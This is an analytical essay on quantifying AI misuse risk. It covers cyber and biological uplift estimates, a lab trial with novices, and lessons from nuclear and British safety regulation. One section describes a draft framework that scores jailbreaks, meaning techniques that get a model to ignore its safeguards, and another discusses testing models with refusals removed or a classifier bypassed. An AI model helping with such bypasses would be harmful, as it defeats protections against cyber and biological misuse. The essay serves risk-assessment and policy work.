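The need for human experts is the main limit on this kind of estimation. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for the ransomware model alone, a process that takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different specialists, and one human expert then checked its figures for implausible ones. These simulated experts also produced the with-AI figures in the table above.

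They could compare the simulated experts with the humans on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. Underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it for anyone who wants to use the estimate as a safety margin.

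The simulated experts also gave some odd estimates, sometimes expecting less harm from a model that could do harder tasks. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, they estimated that AI would reduce the risk. They reasoned partly that current tools hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also replaced the baseline's lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, and that alone lowers the average. The reduction is therefore not good evidence that AI makes those attacks less dangerous.

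The human experts were not entirely consistent either. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same estimate for every level of ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the others', as might be expected. The correlation between distance and width ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some adjusted their confidence sensibly and others hardly did.

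In the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors search for hazards, then quantify the risk along each pathway to harm and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. The method covers a wider range of harms than the nine cyber scenarios. It still depends on judgement because the assessors choose the numbers, and two teams could disagree as much as groups A and B did. The workbook would show at which step they began to disagree.

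### A forecast of epidemics

There are no records for biological weapons comparable to those for ransomware, and researchers have instead asked experts directly about the final outcome. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with good track records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

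The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if governments also made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers put strong safeguards on their models. If each epidemic killed at least 100,000 people, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and the two measures together would prevent most of them.

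These figures give a probability, a severity and a period, which a capability threshold does not. They also estimate how much difference safeguards make, which developers have to consider. But a median doesn't show how far apart the experts were, and nobody can check a yearly chance of 0.3% against events within a working lifetime. Each figure also combines the experts' judgments about an attacker's motives, materials and skill, the response of health authorities and the effect of a model.

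Most of the study's experts expected models to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but a test run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in 2025. This doesn't refute the 1.5%, because people can be wrong about the pace of AI and right about epidemics. It does mean that the condition attached to the 1.5% had already been met, and that most of the experts had badly misjudged the part of the question that was easiest to verify.

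### Novices at the laboratory bench

The forecast is conditional on a test score, and the laboratory trial helps to show how much such scores mean for practical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues, who published the trial in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups and gave both the same harmless tasks, which together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had AI models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

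CSIS reports strong results on troubleshooting tests and written protocols, but the trial found no increase in the number of people who finished the work. The trial is therefore evidence against inferring a rise to 1.5% directly from a test result.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, which means the models might have cut the novices' chances to a fifth or nearly tripled them. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

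Hong and colleagues learned more from the separate tasks, because more people succeeded at them. The group with AI did better on four of the five. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. But the range includes both a slight hindrance and a doubling, so it is too wide to show whether the models were above or below a threshold of two.

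As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with that year's models, and this trial did not study trained attackers. A developer could address Anthropic's complaint that laboratory studies are slow by starting a trial with each new generation of models and tracking the trend across them, though recruiting several hundred participants each time would be expensive.

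### Scores on an ordinal scale

Some developers have chosen a rougher approach to likelihood. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards, when they help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it works rather like the scores that security teams already give to software flaws. Raters give a jailbreak between zero and three points on each of four questions:

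- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily somebody can use it;
- how easily somebody can find it.

The first two questions make up severity and the last two make up likelihood. The points add up to a rating from low to critical, and the first question limits how high or low that rating can go.

These scores are ordinal, meaning they rank levels without measuring how far apart they are. A three for ease of discovery means anyone can look the technique up, and a zero means finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment. The scale does not show whether a three makes misuse twice or a thousand times as likely as a two.

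Two jailbreaks with the same severity score can also get the same likelihood score but have very different numbers of users. For example, one might be hard to find but easy to use, with one point for discovery and three for use, while the other is easy to find but takes skill, with three and one. Both get four points for likelihood. If ten criminals find the first and all of them can use it, it has ten users. If 10,000 find the second and one in twenty has the skill, it has 500. These figures are invented, and others could give the first more users without changing either score.

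The framework adds scores, but the probabilities of the steps in a chain should be multiplied. It also doesn't account for the number of attackers or a period of time, so "likelihood" here means ease of attack. Finally, its baseline changes as other tools improve. A jailbreak scores zero on the first question if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, so the same technique can score lower in 2028 than in 2026 even though it can do the same damage.

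The scores are a reasonable way for a security team to decide which jailbreaks to fix first when it can't fix them all at once, and probably better than arguing about invented probabilities. The team can't use them to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the draft yet and is taking comments until 21 December.

### Decisions that a wide estimate could support

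Murray and colleagues don't recommend using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for setting priorities and pinpointing where experts disagree. That is a fair description of what the ransomware estimate can do today, but such estimates may be able to do more with better inputs.

Whether a 200-fold range is precise enough for a decision depends on where the limit lies. Suppose a regulator tolerated $10 billion of damage a year from this kind of ransomware. The whole range, from $9 million to $1.75 billion, would fall below the limit, and the regulator wouldn't need a better estimate. If the limit were $1 billion, it would fall inside the range. The regulator could then require, for instance, that the damage have at most a 5% chance of exceeding $1 billion. The estimate fails that test, because it gives a 5% chance of more than $1.75 billion. A rule of this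 kind counts uncertainty against the developer, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better data.

This works only if the experts' ranges are wide enough. If experts are overconfident, the true chance of exceeding $1.75 billion is more than 5%. In the ransomware study, human experts also gave larger estimates of the increases than simulated experts did. A regulator would at least want human estimates and a record of how accurate earlier ones were. Cybercrime analysts could start such a record now by publishing yearly forecasts of attacks and losses and comparing them with insurer and police reports.

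Comparisons between options may be safer to use than absolute risk estimates. An expert who puts the risk of an epidemic five times too high may do so both with and without DNA screening, in which case the ratio between the two estimates would not change. The forecast that safeguards would undo most of the increase is therefore a better guide to policy than the 1.5% figure. Comparisons can still be wrong if an error affects only one side, such as too much faith in screening.

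The developers' claim that likelihoods cannot be estimated is too strong for ordinary cybercrime. Researchers outside the companies used public data and nine volunteers to produce an estimate that anyone can examine and correct. The claim is closer to the truth for biological attacks. The available figures are pooled opinions about an event without a useful record, and the results of the one trial that measured part of the chain are consistent with anything from hindrance to a near tripling. A developer could publish such figures as rough judgements, but a release decision that depended on the difference between 0.4% and 1.5% would have very little evidence behind it.

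Better tests of models would remove only part of the uncertainty in the cyber estimates. Murray and colleagues found that the four factors contributed about equally to that uncertainty. Even a perfect measurement of how a model changes an attack's chance of success would leave the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage uncertain. Insurers, victims, the police and some developers hold much of the missing information. Google's researchers, for example, have already used incident records from the company's threat-intelligence teams to study how attackers use AI.

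## What nuclear regulation shows about fixed design limits and estimated risk

Nuclear regulators also had to make decisions before anyone could estimate the probability of the accidents they feared. They relied on fixed rules for almost three decades and began to calculate risk only in the 1970s. AI developers can cite this history as a precedent for fixed rules, and safety engineers can cite it as a precedent for calculating risk.

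### From distance to design-basis accidents

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency then in charge of American reactors, set up a committee of independent experts on reactor safety. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a short history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an early rule the committee proposed. The rule would have set the distance between each reactor and the public, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, that came to 0.01 × 500 = 5 miles.

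The committee didn't estimate how likely an accident was, and argued that it had to be this cautious because it knew so little. Its rule had the same form as a capability threshold, since a measurable property of the reactor determined how much protection it needed. The rule soon proved unworkable because it required such large zones. Those around Hanford's reactors extended past the boundary of a huge, remote site, and a large modern power reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need a zone extending about 17 miles.

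Regulators came to rely on the design of the plant instead. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes as the NRC's historian that reactor safety rested on conservative design, several independent layers of protection (defence in depth), and design-basis accidents. A design-basis accident is one that the regulator fixes in advance and that the plant must be shown to withstand. For the loss of cooling water, the method has four steps:

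1. Designers assume that the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks clean through, so that water pours out of both ends.
2. They assume that the worst single failure in the safety equipment happens at the same time, such as an emergency pump that doesn't start.
3. They calculate how hot the fuel gets with the equipment that still works.
4. They compare the result with limits that the regulator has set.

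The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), sets the limits. The calculated temperature of the cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel, may not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, or produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the fuel gives off significant heat. Designers have to repeat the calculation for smaller pipe breaks and breaks in other locations, to be sure they have found the worst case.

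A calculated temperature of 2,190 °F passes and one of 2,210 °F fails, however rarely large pipes break. The regulation requires a "high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits, but this requirement accounts for possible errors in the calculation. Regulators consider the likelihood of an accident earlier, when they decide which accidents are credible. Bartel notes that designers had to plan for a loss of outside electricity but not for a meteor strike.

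Regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as proxies for a core that water can still cool, according to *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026). Cladding that gets too hot in steam becomes brittle and may shatter, and experimenters can heat samples to find out when that happens. Later research found other ways in which cladding becomes brittle, and the NRC proposed new limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. Its staff sent the commissioners a draft final rule with a covering paper, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (McCree, 2016), but the old limits were still in force in July 2026. The NRC (2021) also rejected petitions that used test data to argue that 2,200 °F was not cautious enough. The process is very slow, but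 people who doubt the limit can challenge it with experimental evidence.

### Early attempts at a probability

The AEC tried repeatedly to estimate the probability of a major accident. The 1957 study WASH-740 calculated that a sudden loss of coolant, combined with the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Wellock reports that the AEC polled experts, put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Bartel explains that some experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would lend support to the idea that one could be found. AI developers now say similar things about estimating the probability of biological attacks.

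When the AEC updated the study in 1965, one contractor estimated that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second method gave odds of between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

Estimates also varied widely for single failures. In a dispute about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed, General Electric claimed odds of less than one in 400 trillion for the resulting accident, while AEC staff put the failure rate of the shutdown system at about one in 1,000. Much of the difficulty came from common causes, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that disables several backups together. If each of two pumps fails on one demand in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000. If a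 tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as the same maintenance mistake, both fail on about one demand in 900. A developer that multiplies the failure rates of two AI safeguards would make the same error if one jailbreak can defeat both.

During this period the AEC continued to license reactors using design-basis accidents and expert judgement. This supports the developers' claim that an organisation can act responsibly without a probability estimate. It is weaker evidence that the AEC chose the right rules, because the AEC had no good way to check them.

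### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1972 critics in Congress and the antinuclear movement were demanding the unpublished update, and the AEC wanted a more reassuring study to put beside it. The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead nearly 60 experts. Their *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in 1975 as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants.

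Rasmussen's team combined fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, with event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Analysts can then use the parts' failure rates to calculate how often each sequence of events would damage the core.

This can change priorities. In an invented example, a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, a small leak occurs once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails in one case in 100 either way. Large breaks then damage the core once in a million years and small leaks once in 100,000 years. Small leaks therefore damage the core ten times as often, although a designer looking for the worst case would start with the large break.

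The team also found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most to the risk in real plants, and that the large breaks regulators had studied so closely mattered less. The study's 1974 draft estimated the probability of a core-damaging accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million the year before. In a fleet of 100 reactors, his rough figure implies one such accident in 10,000 years, and the draft's estimate implies one in 170 years. The study found that the consequences of most accidents would be smaller than many people feared.

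By the time the final report came out, the NRC had replaced the AEC as regulator. The NRC used the report as good publicity, announcing that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. Wellock explains that critics objected to comparing well-measured risks, such as those of air travel, with Rasmussen's very uncertain estimates. They also faulted the study's data and calculations.

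After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. They reported in 1978 that they couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, and that it greatly understated the uncertainty in them. They found that there was too little data in many cases and that the study's team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures. But they praised the method and considered fault trees and event trees the best available tools where the data were adequate.

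The NRC followed this distinction in its policy statement of January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the overall estimate of accident risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method in its decisions. A survey of its staff had found only three uses of the study that needed reconsidering.

AI developers are right that a total risk figure built on poor data can mislead, especially if the organisation publishing it wants to reassure people. But Rasmussen's team found that small leaks mattered by mapping chains of events and comparing them, and that finding held up even though the team's total risk figure did not. The ransomware estimate by Murray and colleagues may also be useful for comparing chains of events, despite its 200-fold range.

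### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, a water pump failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a maintenance problem kept the backup pumps from supplying water. A relief valve opened to release pressure but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing its coolant. They shut off pumps the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building held, and Bartel reports no significant radiation dose to the public.

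The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling running. It also blamed their poor training and confusing written procedures. Operators at another plant had already made the same mistake, and 13 months before the accident an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that a repeat could be very serious, but nobody sent operators new instructions.

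The commission also criticised the design-basis method. Regulators and companies had concentrated on large breaks and assumed that a plant that could survive those would survive anything smaller. A large break develops so fast that machines must respond automatically, whereas a small one leaves time for people to make mistakes. When it licensed the plant, the NRC had also accepted that hydrogen would not reach a significant concentration for weeks after a large break. The commission found that in the accident, the core produced enough hydrogen within ten hours to cause a burn or explosion that raised the pressure in the containment building by 28 pounds per square inch.

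This is the strongest nuclear evidence against relying on a list of severe scenarios. The plant had met its fixed limits on paper, and the commission thought people had come to equate meeting the rules with being safe. A developer could make the same mistake with a model that falls below every capability threshold.

The accident is weaker evidence that a risk estimate would have prevented the damage. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks as a major danger four years earlier, but Bartel notes that it had not identified the possibility that operators would turn off the pumps because they misread an instrument. It had also analysed a different make of reactor. Thomas H. Pigford, one of the commissioners, pointed out in his *Supplemental View* that analysts had already predicted an accident of this type. That knowledge had not reached the people who ran the plant. Estimates of human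 error are also still a weak point. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has objected that plant risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows.

### Safety goals and core damage

The NRC did not state how much risk it was aiming for until 1986, when it issued a policy statement on safety goals. One numerical goal was that people living near a plant should not face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident greater than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal applied the same percentage to deaths from cancer. The NRC used these goals mainly to judge its own regulations and did not make them a condition of each licence.

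Deaths among neighbours are hard to calculate, because they depend on the weather and on how well an evacuation goes. The NRC therefore uses intermediate measures. One is core damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that a reactor's fuel suffers severe damage, with a benchmark of one in 10,000. Another is the frequency of a large release of radioactivity before people can leave, with a benchmark of one in 100,000. If such a release gave a neighbour, for example, a 3% chance of death, the risk would be 0.00001 × 0.03, or 3 in 10 million a year, which is within the goal. These measures are proxies for harm, as capability thresholds are, but the NRC can connect them to a stated limit on deaths through a calculation that others can check.

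Regulatory Guide 1.174, first published in 1998, explains how the NRC uses core damage frequency when a plant's owner wants to change something in its licence, such as how long a backup generator may be out of service for repairs.

| Calculated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Normal response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC considers the change, usually without asking for the plant's total |
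| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC does not normally consider it |

The limit on total risk stops small increases from adding up indefinitely, even when each is within the limit for a single change. If a plant's total is 0.00003 a year, seven changes that each add 0.000009 would bring it to 0.000093, and an eighth would take it above the limit of 0.0001. Developers who compare each new model only with the best existing one have no limit on the total, so small increases can keep adding up.

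Meeting these limits does not guarantee approval. The change must also comply with existing regulations (unless the owner obtains an exemption), preserve several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins and allow for monitoring afterwards. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" and has rejected a "risk-based" approach, in which the calculated risk alone would settle the decision. Bartel records that the agency's 1995 policy was to use risk assessment in a way that "complements the NRC's deterministic approach", where "deterministic" refers to fixed rules of the design-basis kind.

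Koessler and colleagues likewise want estimates to inform decisions without determining them, so the NRC's practice partly answers the objection that their limit is too weak. The important difference is that a reactor owner with a very favourable risk estimate still has to keep the cladding below 2,200 °F, and the NRC decides whether to approve the change.

### Part 53

In 2026 the NRC gave estimated risk a larger role through a new licensing route called Part 53. Its existing routes, Parts 50 and 52 of its regulations, developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water. Part 53 also covers designs that use other coolants. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC approved the new route on 25 March during a "wholesale revision" of its rules under an executive order. Part 53 took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026).

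Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 is optional and less prescriptive, and that the older routes remain available. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) cautions that this flexibility requires more analysis from applicants, who must build robust risk models and show that their designs meet performance-based safety criteria. *Nuclear AI, Key to Implementing Part 53's Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Licensing* (2026), by Nucleation Capital, an investor in the sector, reports that the NRC has since proposed extending the same approach to Parts 50 and 52.

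American regulators can rely more on estimated risk after half a century of practice with it, partly because they have decades of operating records. Bartel notes that a second large study in 1990 used 15 years of new data and found plants safer than the first study had. New kinds of reactor don't have such records, so their risk models will have to depend more on component tests and physical calculation. AI developers would start from a weaker position than the developers of these new reactors.

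### What a capability trigger shares with a design-basis accident

Neither capability triggers nor design-basis accidents require an estimate of how often the dangerous event will happen. Both apply a decision rule to a severe scenario under cautious assumptions. For example, reactor designers assume that a pump has failed, and model testers remove the model's refusals and use the best tools they have.

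The reactor cooling calculation shows whether the protections work when something goes wrong, whereas a capability evaluation shows how dangerous the model could be without protections, which is closer to measuring the heat in the core. A better counterpart to the cooling calculation is a test of the safeguards, such as the ones OpenAI includes in its Safeguards Reports. A developer could apply the single-failure rule to these tests by assuming that its best safeguard has failed, for instance because somebody has published a way round the classifier, and checking whether the remaining safeguards still keep misuse within a limit.

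Developers could also borrow the error-reporting rule in 10 CFR 50.46. If a reactor's owner finds an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, it must report the error to the NRC within 30 days, with a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Under a similar rule for AI, if better prompting raised a released model's test score by more than a set margin, the developer would have to tell a regulator and explain what it would do.

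### Deliberate attack

Nuclear regulators have not estimated risk in every area. The 1986 safety goals leave out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk. For attacks on nuclear plants, it uses a design-basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The rule, 10 CFR 73.1, which the NRC revised in 2007, describes attackers who are well trained, dedicated and willing to die, and who may have help from an insider and may use a vehicle bomb or a cyberattack. The NRC keeps a more detailed version secret. At least every three years, mock attackers test the guards at each power plant.

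The best nuclear precedent for the developers is a mature regulator's use of a fixed attacker profile after it decided that it couldn't estimate the frequency of deliberate attacks. Anthropic's example of a person with an undergraduate science degree and Karnofsky's attacker with $50,000 and six months are profiles of the same kind.

| | Design-basis accident | Design-basis threat | Capability trigger |
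|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Break of the largest pipe, plus one failure | Trained attackers with inside help | Often a type of attacker seeking help from a model |
| Test | Calculation of how the cooling performs | Mock attack on the defended plant | The model's ability, usually with refusals reduced |
| Pass mark | Limits on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen | The guards protect the plant | The model lacks the described ability |
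| Frequency of the event | Only in choosing credible accidents | Not in the test | Not in the test |
| Who sets it | Regulator | Regulator | Developer |

The precedent justifies using an attacker profile without an estimate of how often attacks will happen, but it doesn't justify letting the company write that profile itself. It also assumes that attackers have to come to the plant, where guards can stop them, whereas a person with a stolen copy of a model's weights can work anywhere. The NRC judges the whole defence, so the equivalent for AI would be to have skilled people try to misuse the model with its safeguards on. Some developers already do that, but usually no outside authority decides how skilled the testers must be.

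### Knowing the plant

Reactor designers could choose a pipe break as a design-basis accident because they knew where the pipes were and how the water behaved. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. It finds that each field combines fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the wider range of risks, and it recommends the same combination for AI. By that standard, developers who only measure capabilities lack both the guarantees and the risk estimates.

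Touzet and colleagues doubt that AI developers can soon provide the fixed-limit half of this approach. Engineers can calculate how a cooling system will behave in a break that has never happened, because they know the physics and can check it by experiment. Developers have no blueprint from which to calculate a model's behaviour. If 1,000 attempts to get round a safeguard all fail, testers can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 0.3% of the time, but they can't extend the result to a method nobody tried. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe. Until that research succeeds, a fixed limit for AI would offer much less assurance than the cladding limit does, even if the developer had derived it carefully.

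The early nuclear limits were less well grounded than this comparison suggests. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer complained that regulation by design-basis accidents was arbitrary, and proposed a curve that set a lower permitted frequency for larger releases of radioactivity. The current cladding regulation dates from January 1974, when dozens of reactors were already running, and it followed contentious hearings on whether emergency cooling would work. So requiring AI developers to have well-tested limits before they release anything is stricter than the standard the nuclear industry met.

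Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI lacks a limit on risk. Nuclear power also lacked one until almost 30 years after the first commercial plants, but the AEC could still refuse a licence. Sam Altman has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Such a body would supply the missing power to refuse a licence more directly than any new method of testing.

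Nuclear operators also plan for what to do if their safety limits fail. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI policies focus on preventing harm through capability evaluations and release decisions, and neglect how institutions would respond if prevention failed. Organisations tend to underinvest in this preparation because a few of them bear most of the cost while the benefits are spread widely. Mengesha suggests adopting advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent forums for coordination, modelled on nuclear safety and pandemic planning.

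Learning from failure may be the hardest practice to copy. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that the NRC revises its rules after accidents, whereas people who fear an AI catastrophe often expect no second chance. It also gives the counterargument that most AI failures so far have been visible and small enough to learn from. This is reasonable for misuse that grows gradually, and a near miss can teach something even about a catastrophe. But somebody has to act on the near miss, and the warning before the Three Mile Island accident had been available for 13 months without being acted on.

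## How much risk is acceptable and who may decide it

Under the NRC's safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. That figure is a judgement about how much extra danger people should have to accept, so it could not have come from a fault tree. The commissioners chose it by comparing reactors with risks Americans already faced, and other regulators have often done the same. No government has set a comparable limit for frontier AI, and people disagree about what to compare AI with and who is entitled to set the limit.

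### Limits drawn from everyday risks

Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whom Khlaaf and Myers West follow on the role of experts, made such comparisons systematic in a 1969 *Science* article, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the dollar benefit per person for activities such as hunting, flying and using electricity, then looked for patterns in what society had tolerated. People seemed to accept risks about a thousand times greater when they chose an activity than when somebody else imposed it on them. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. Starr thought people judged other risks against the death rate from disease.

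Starr's pattern implies that the limit on risk from AI-assisted weapons should be far stricter than the limit on risk from a chatbot's medical advice. People choose to rely on the chatbot, but the victims of an epidemic caused by such a weapon would not have chosen the risk.

The weak step is assuming that people find a risk acceptable because they have put up with it. They may not have known about it or had any alternative. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues tested this assumption by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents generally thought the existing risks were too high. But the levels they called acceptable were higher for more beneficial activities, which partly supports Starr.

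### The British limits

Britain has the best-known general framework for deciding how much risk is tolerable. A public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidance on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988 and extended the framework to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. HSE expresses the limits as one person's chance of death per year.

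| Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE based the limit for workers on roughly the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily faced, and made the limit for the public ten times stricter because the public doesn't choose the risk and gets no wages for it. It chose one in a million because that is very small compared with the background risk of death, about one in a hundred a year averaged over a lifetime. HSE calls these figures guidelines, and most industries keep risks well below the upper limits.

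The gas vessel's limit of one death in 50,000 years falls in the middle band, so after meeting it the company would still have to adopt any further protection whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the lives it would save.

That duty could settle some decisions about AI safeguards even with very poor estimates. The forecasters mentioned earlier thought that DNA screening and strong safeguards together would cut the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 1.5% to 0.4%. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the two measures would prevent 0.011 × 100,000 = 1,100 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, they would be worth $11 billion a year. At a hypothetical cost of $100 million, they would be worth adopting even if the forecasters had overstated the benefit a hundredfold. The framework also needs an upper limit because this calculation can't determine whether the remaining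 0.4% is tolerable.

### Risk to a person and risk of a disaster

The British limits on individual risk don't transfer easily to AI. HSE wrote them for people who work in or live near a particular plant. If everyone in a country of 340 million faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from AI, 34,000 people would die each year.

They are also little help in judging rare disasters. If an epidemic that kills 100,000 people has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 300 deaths a year. Spread over eight billion people, this is a risk of about 1 in 27 million each, far below the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for a single major industrial site, where it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A yearly chance of 0.3% is 15 times that limit. The comparison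 is inexact because the forecast covers the whole world and every human cause, but it shows that whether a risk is judged acceptable can depend on the measure used.

Khlaaf and Myers West explain that Starr drew a similar distinction. Under what he called an individual value system, one person disabled for a year harms society more than 365 people disabled for a day each. He thought that autocratic and military organisations give too much weight to societal risk, while democracies use a mix. Khlaaf and Myers West see the military emphasis in American AI policy as a shift towards the autocratic pattern. But a democratic regulator such as HSE also sets separate limits on catastrophes, so this doesn't show that AI companies are wrong to concentrate on them. It is a better argument against concentrating only on catastrophes.

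### At least as good as before

A regulator can avoid setting a numerical limit on risk by comparing a new system with an existing one. Since 2003, a French decree has required a new rail-based public transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems. Engineers call this principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Because the requirement applies to overall safety, a designer may accept a worse result in one part of the system if another part makes up for it.

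Under GAMAB, the accepted level of risk cannot rise, because each new system must be at least as safe as the last, whereas a rule that allows each AI model a small increase over the last lets the total keep rising. Suppose that existing models add 0.001 successful attacks a year and that a new one without safeguards would add 0.005. A rule like GAMAB would require safeguards that prevented at least 80% of the new model's added attacks, while a rule against "significant" increases might accept weaker safeguards.

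GAMAB has gaps too. It limits the risk per journey, so it allows twice as many deaths if the number of passengers doubles. It also needs a comparable existing system. A model that gives expert advice on virology could be compared with a search engine, a textbook or a human adviser, and the choice of comparison would largely determine the result.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the benchmark when AI takes over human work in safety-critical uses, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. The public may also want AI to be safer than humans. In a 2019 survey of 499 people, Liu, Yang and Xu found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them equally. Half the respondents hoped for traffic risk at about a hundredth of today's level.

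### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, while absolute risk is the total that people face. OpenAI uses a marginal comparison when it decides which dangers to track. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires them to be "net new" compared with the tools of an earlier year. OpenAI also defines its High level as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm, and its Critical level as introducing unprecedented ones. These baselines are fairly stable. But when OpenAI considers lowering its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model, the baseline includes that model and rises with the risk from it.

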